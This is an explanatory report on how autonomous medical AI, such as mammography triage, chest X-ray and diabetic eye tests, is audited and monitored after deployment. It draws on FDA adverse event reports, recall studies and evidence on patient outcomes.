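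Hospitals can check a useful number of cases sooner by pooling their audits, and the Royal College of Radiologists encourages them to share findings across NHS networks. Fifteen hospitals like Leiden could check 3,000 cases in a year. But the combined error rate could look acceptable even if the software performed badly at one of them.

### Linking closed cases to later scans and cancer registries

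A search of later medical records can cover nearly all closed cases, so it is better at finding rare, serious errors than a random sample, which leaves most cases unchecked. The college says an audit should ideally compare the software's results with pathology results or the patient's final outcome. If neither is available, the audit can use a radiologist's report or later scans.

For a breast screening programme, this could work as follows:

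1. The programme matches the women whose mammograms it closed against a cancer registry.
2. Radiologists look again at the mammograms of those who later had a cancer diagnosis. Mixing in mammograms from healthy women stops the radiologists from knowing which ones should show cancer.
3. The programme counts the cancers that were already visible when the software called the mammogram normal.

The last step leaves out cancers that grew after the mammogram. Registry matching also finds cancers that both the software and a radiologist would have missed, but it is slow because interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, take time to appear.

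Some errors on chest X-rays would appear much sooner. The man in Copenhagen whose pneumonia ChestLink missed had a CT scan five hours later, so a weekly search for abnormal scans after a closed X-ray would have found him. That search would miss patients who recovered without a scan or went to another hospital. The American eye tests may be harder to follow up, because the family doctor's office that did the test and the eye specialist who later finds the disease often keep separate records.

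### ATMON and daily monitoring in breast screening

Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, uses data that are available sooner than cancer registry data. According to Vara, it tracks each site's operating point, mammography equipment, system health, daily performance, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If any of these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. The company is the only source for this description, and its announcements do not include the limits or how often a site has crossed them.

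The sites in PRAIM show which of these measures could reveal a problem quickly. The average site screened about 1,900 women a month. The table uses PRAIM's overall rates, and its last column gives the range that about 95% of months would fall within if results varied only by chance.

| Monthly count at one site | Expected | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms classed as normal | 1,080 | 1,035 to 1,120 |
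| Women recalled | 72 | 55 to 89 |
| Cancers detected | 12 | 5 to 19 |

The share of cases closed is the most sensitive measure. If it rose from 57% to 60%, the site would close about 1,140 mammograms a month, which is outside the expected range. A sudden fault that raised the share to 80% would be obvious within a day. A programme could also monitor the distribution of the software's scores, which might shift before many scores crossed the threshold. For example, a new machine that produced blurrier pictures might lower the scores of all mammograms.

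These measures can also change for harmless reasons. Vara notes that several European programmes are extending the ages they screen. If younger women join, the share of mammograms the software classes as normal may change even though the software works as well as before.

A rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. At PRAIM's rate, a site that left these mammograms unread would miss about one cancer every five months that radiologists would have found. If the software became three times worse, the site would miss roughly one more cancer every three months, too few to notice in a monthly count that normally varies between 5 and 19. The overall scores might not change either, because fewer than 1% of the women have cancer.

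Vara says ATMON draws on seven years of monitoring the software's performance on every case. Radiologists were also reading mammograms in that period, so the company could compare the software's results with theirs. A programme that lets the software close cases without a radiologist reading them cannot make that comparison for more than half of its mammograms.

Returning a site to human reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software had been closing 57% of a site's cases, its radiologists would have 1,900 mammograms a month to read instead of about 820. Vara compares the software to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control, but a programme that had cut its radiologists' hours might have nobody free to take over. The programme would also have to decide whether to reread the mammograms the software closed before the alarm.

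### One adverse event report for the American eye tests

As of May 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* page of safety data on the autonomous eye tests listed one adverse event report and no recalls. The report, from 2025, lists glaucoma and increased eye pressure. The page appears to cover the years since 2021.

That does not show the software made a mistake. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* states that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, so a correct negative result could have falsely reassured someone who had it. Or the drops used to widen the pupils might have raised the pressure in the eye.

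The tests must have made far more errors than the single report would suggest. Insurance claims suggest that American clinics did about 38,000 of these tests between January 2021 and June 2023. If 10% of the people tested had more than mild retinopathy and the software missed one in eight of them, as IDx-DR did in its main trial, about 475 people with the disease received a negative result.

Few of those errors would lead to a report, even if everyone followed the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Most of the people IDx-DR missed in its trial had early disease, which may cause no symptoms for years. A missed case also may not count as a malfunction, since the FDA expected the device to miss some.

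Babic and colleagues make a similar argument about risk predictions. If a program gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, nobody can tell from that patient alone whether it malfunctioned. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. The FDA's system collects reports about individual events, so it can easily miss errors that show up only across a group.

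One paper found 943 adverse event reports, filed between 2010 and 2023, for 823 AI devices. None concerned the product type that covers the autonomous eye tests. A laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose meter accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but its table gives 82% for the four product types with the most reports.

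The FDA's database does not show how often people use each product, and some makers may report more carefully than others, so a product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, which makes it hard to investigate whether a particular clinic or group of patients had a problem.

Reports about software are rare in general. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 for standalone medical software between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Software cannot break inside a patient as an implant can, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in safety. But a software error can also be harder to notice than a broken implant, because a wrong negative result looks the same as a correct one.

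### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. A recall can mean correcting a product instead of withdrawing it. There were 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recall events happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

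Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if companies had labelled them as recalls, so a company that fixed its program through a routine update would have no recall on its record.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether safety reports are associated with recalls. They searched the FDA's adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices.

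| Reports or notices found | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| Total | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |

Devices with a report were about ten times as likely to be recalled, so the reports contain useful information. But about half of the recalled devices had no report in either source, so a hospital that relied on these databases would have had no warning about them.

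Both studies found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In Ren's data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference was less certain after the researchers adjusted for other device features. The autonomous eye tests had clinical trials, which is somewhat reassuring, but this does not show how they perform in daily use.

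Two recalls involved products similar to the autonomous systems. In 2022 Diagnos recalled its retinal analysis software, CARA, because some of its AI features might have lacked approval, according to RecallCheck's *CARA (Computer Assisted Retinal Analysis)* (2022). Users were to return to an earlier version. RecallCheck's *DermaSensor* (2025) describes a recall of nine units of a skin cancer device that might give incorrect results or delay a patient's referral. DermaSensor assists a physician who has already found a suspicious lesion, so it is not autonomous.

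No published account appears to describe a patient harmed because ChestLink or Vara's software closed their case. That is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals and screening programmes appear to have rarely used either program without a reader.

### Three of 1,357 devices with evidence on patient outcomes

Few AI devices have trials that show whether they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, 12 of which had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

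The title claims more than the search can support. The reviewers looked for trial numbers in the FDA's summaries and ran an automated search for publications about patient outcomes. They could have missed trials that began after a device was authorised, such as the ACCESS trial of IDx-DR. Finding ACCESS would not have added to the three, however, because it measured whether young people had an eye examination, not whether they kept their sight.

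The review also describes a failure that individual incident reports could easily have missed. More than half of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. To calculate the 67% figure, researchers had to count every patient with sepsis, including those the software had not flagged.
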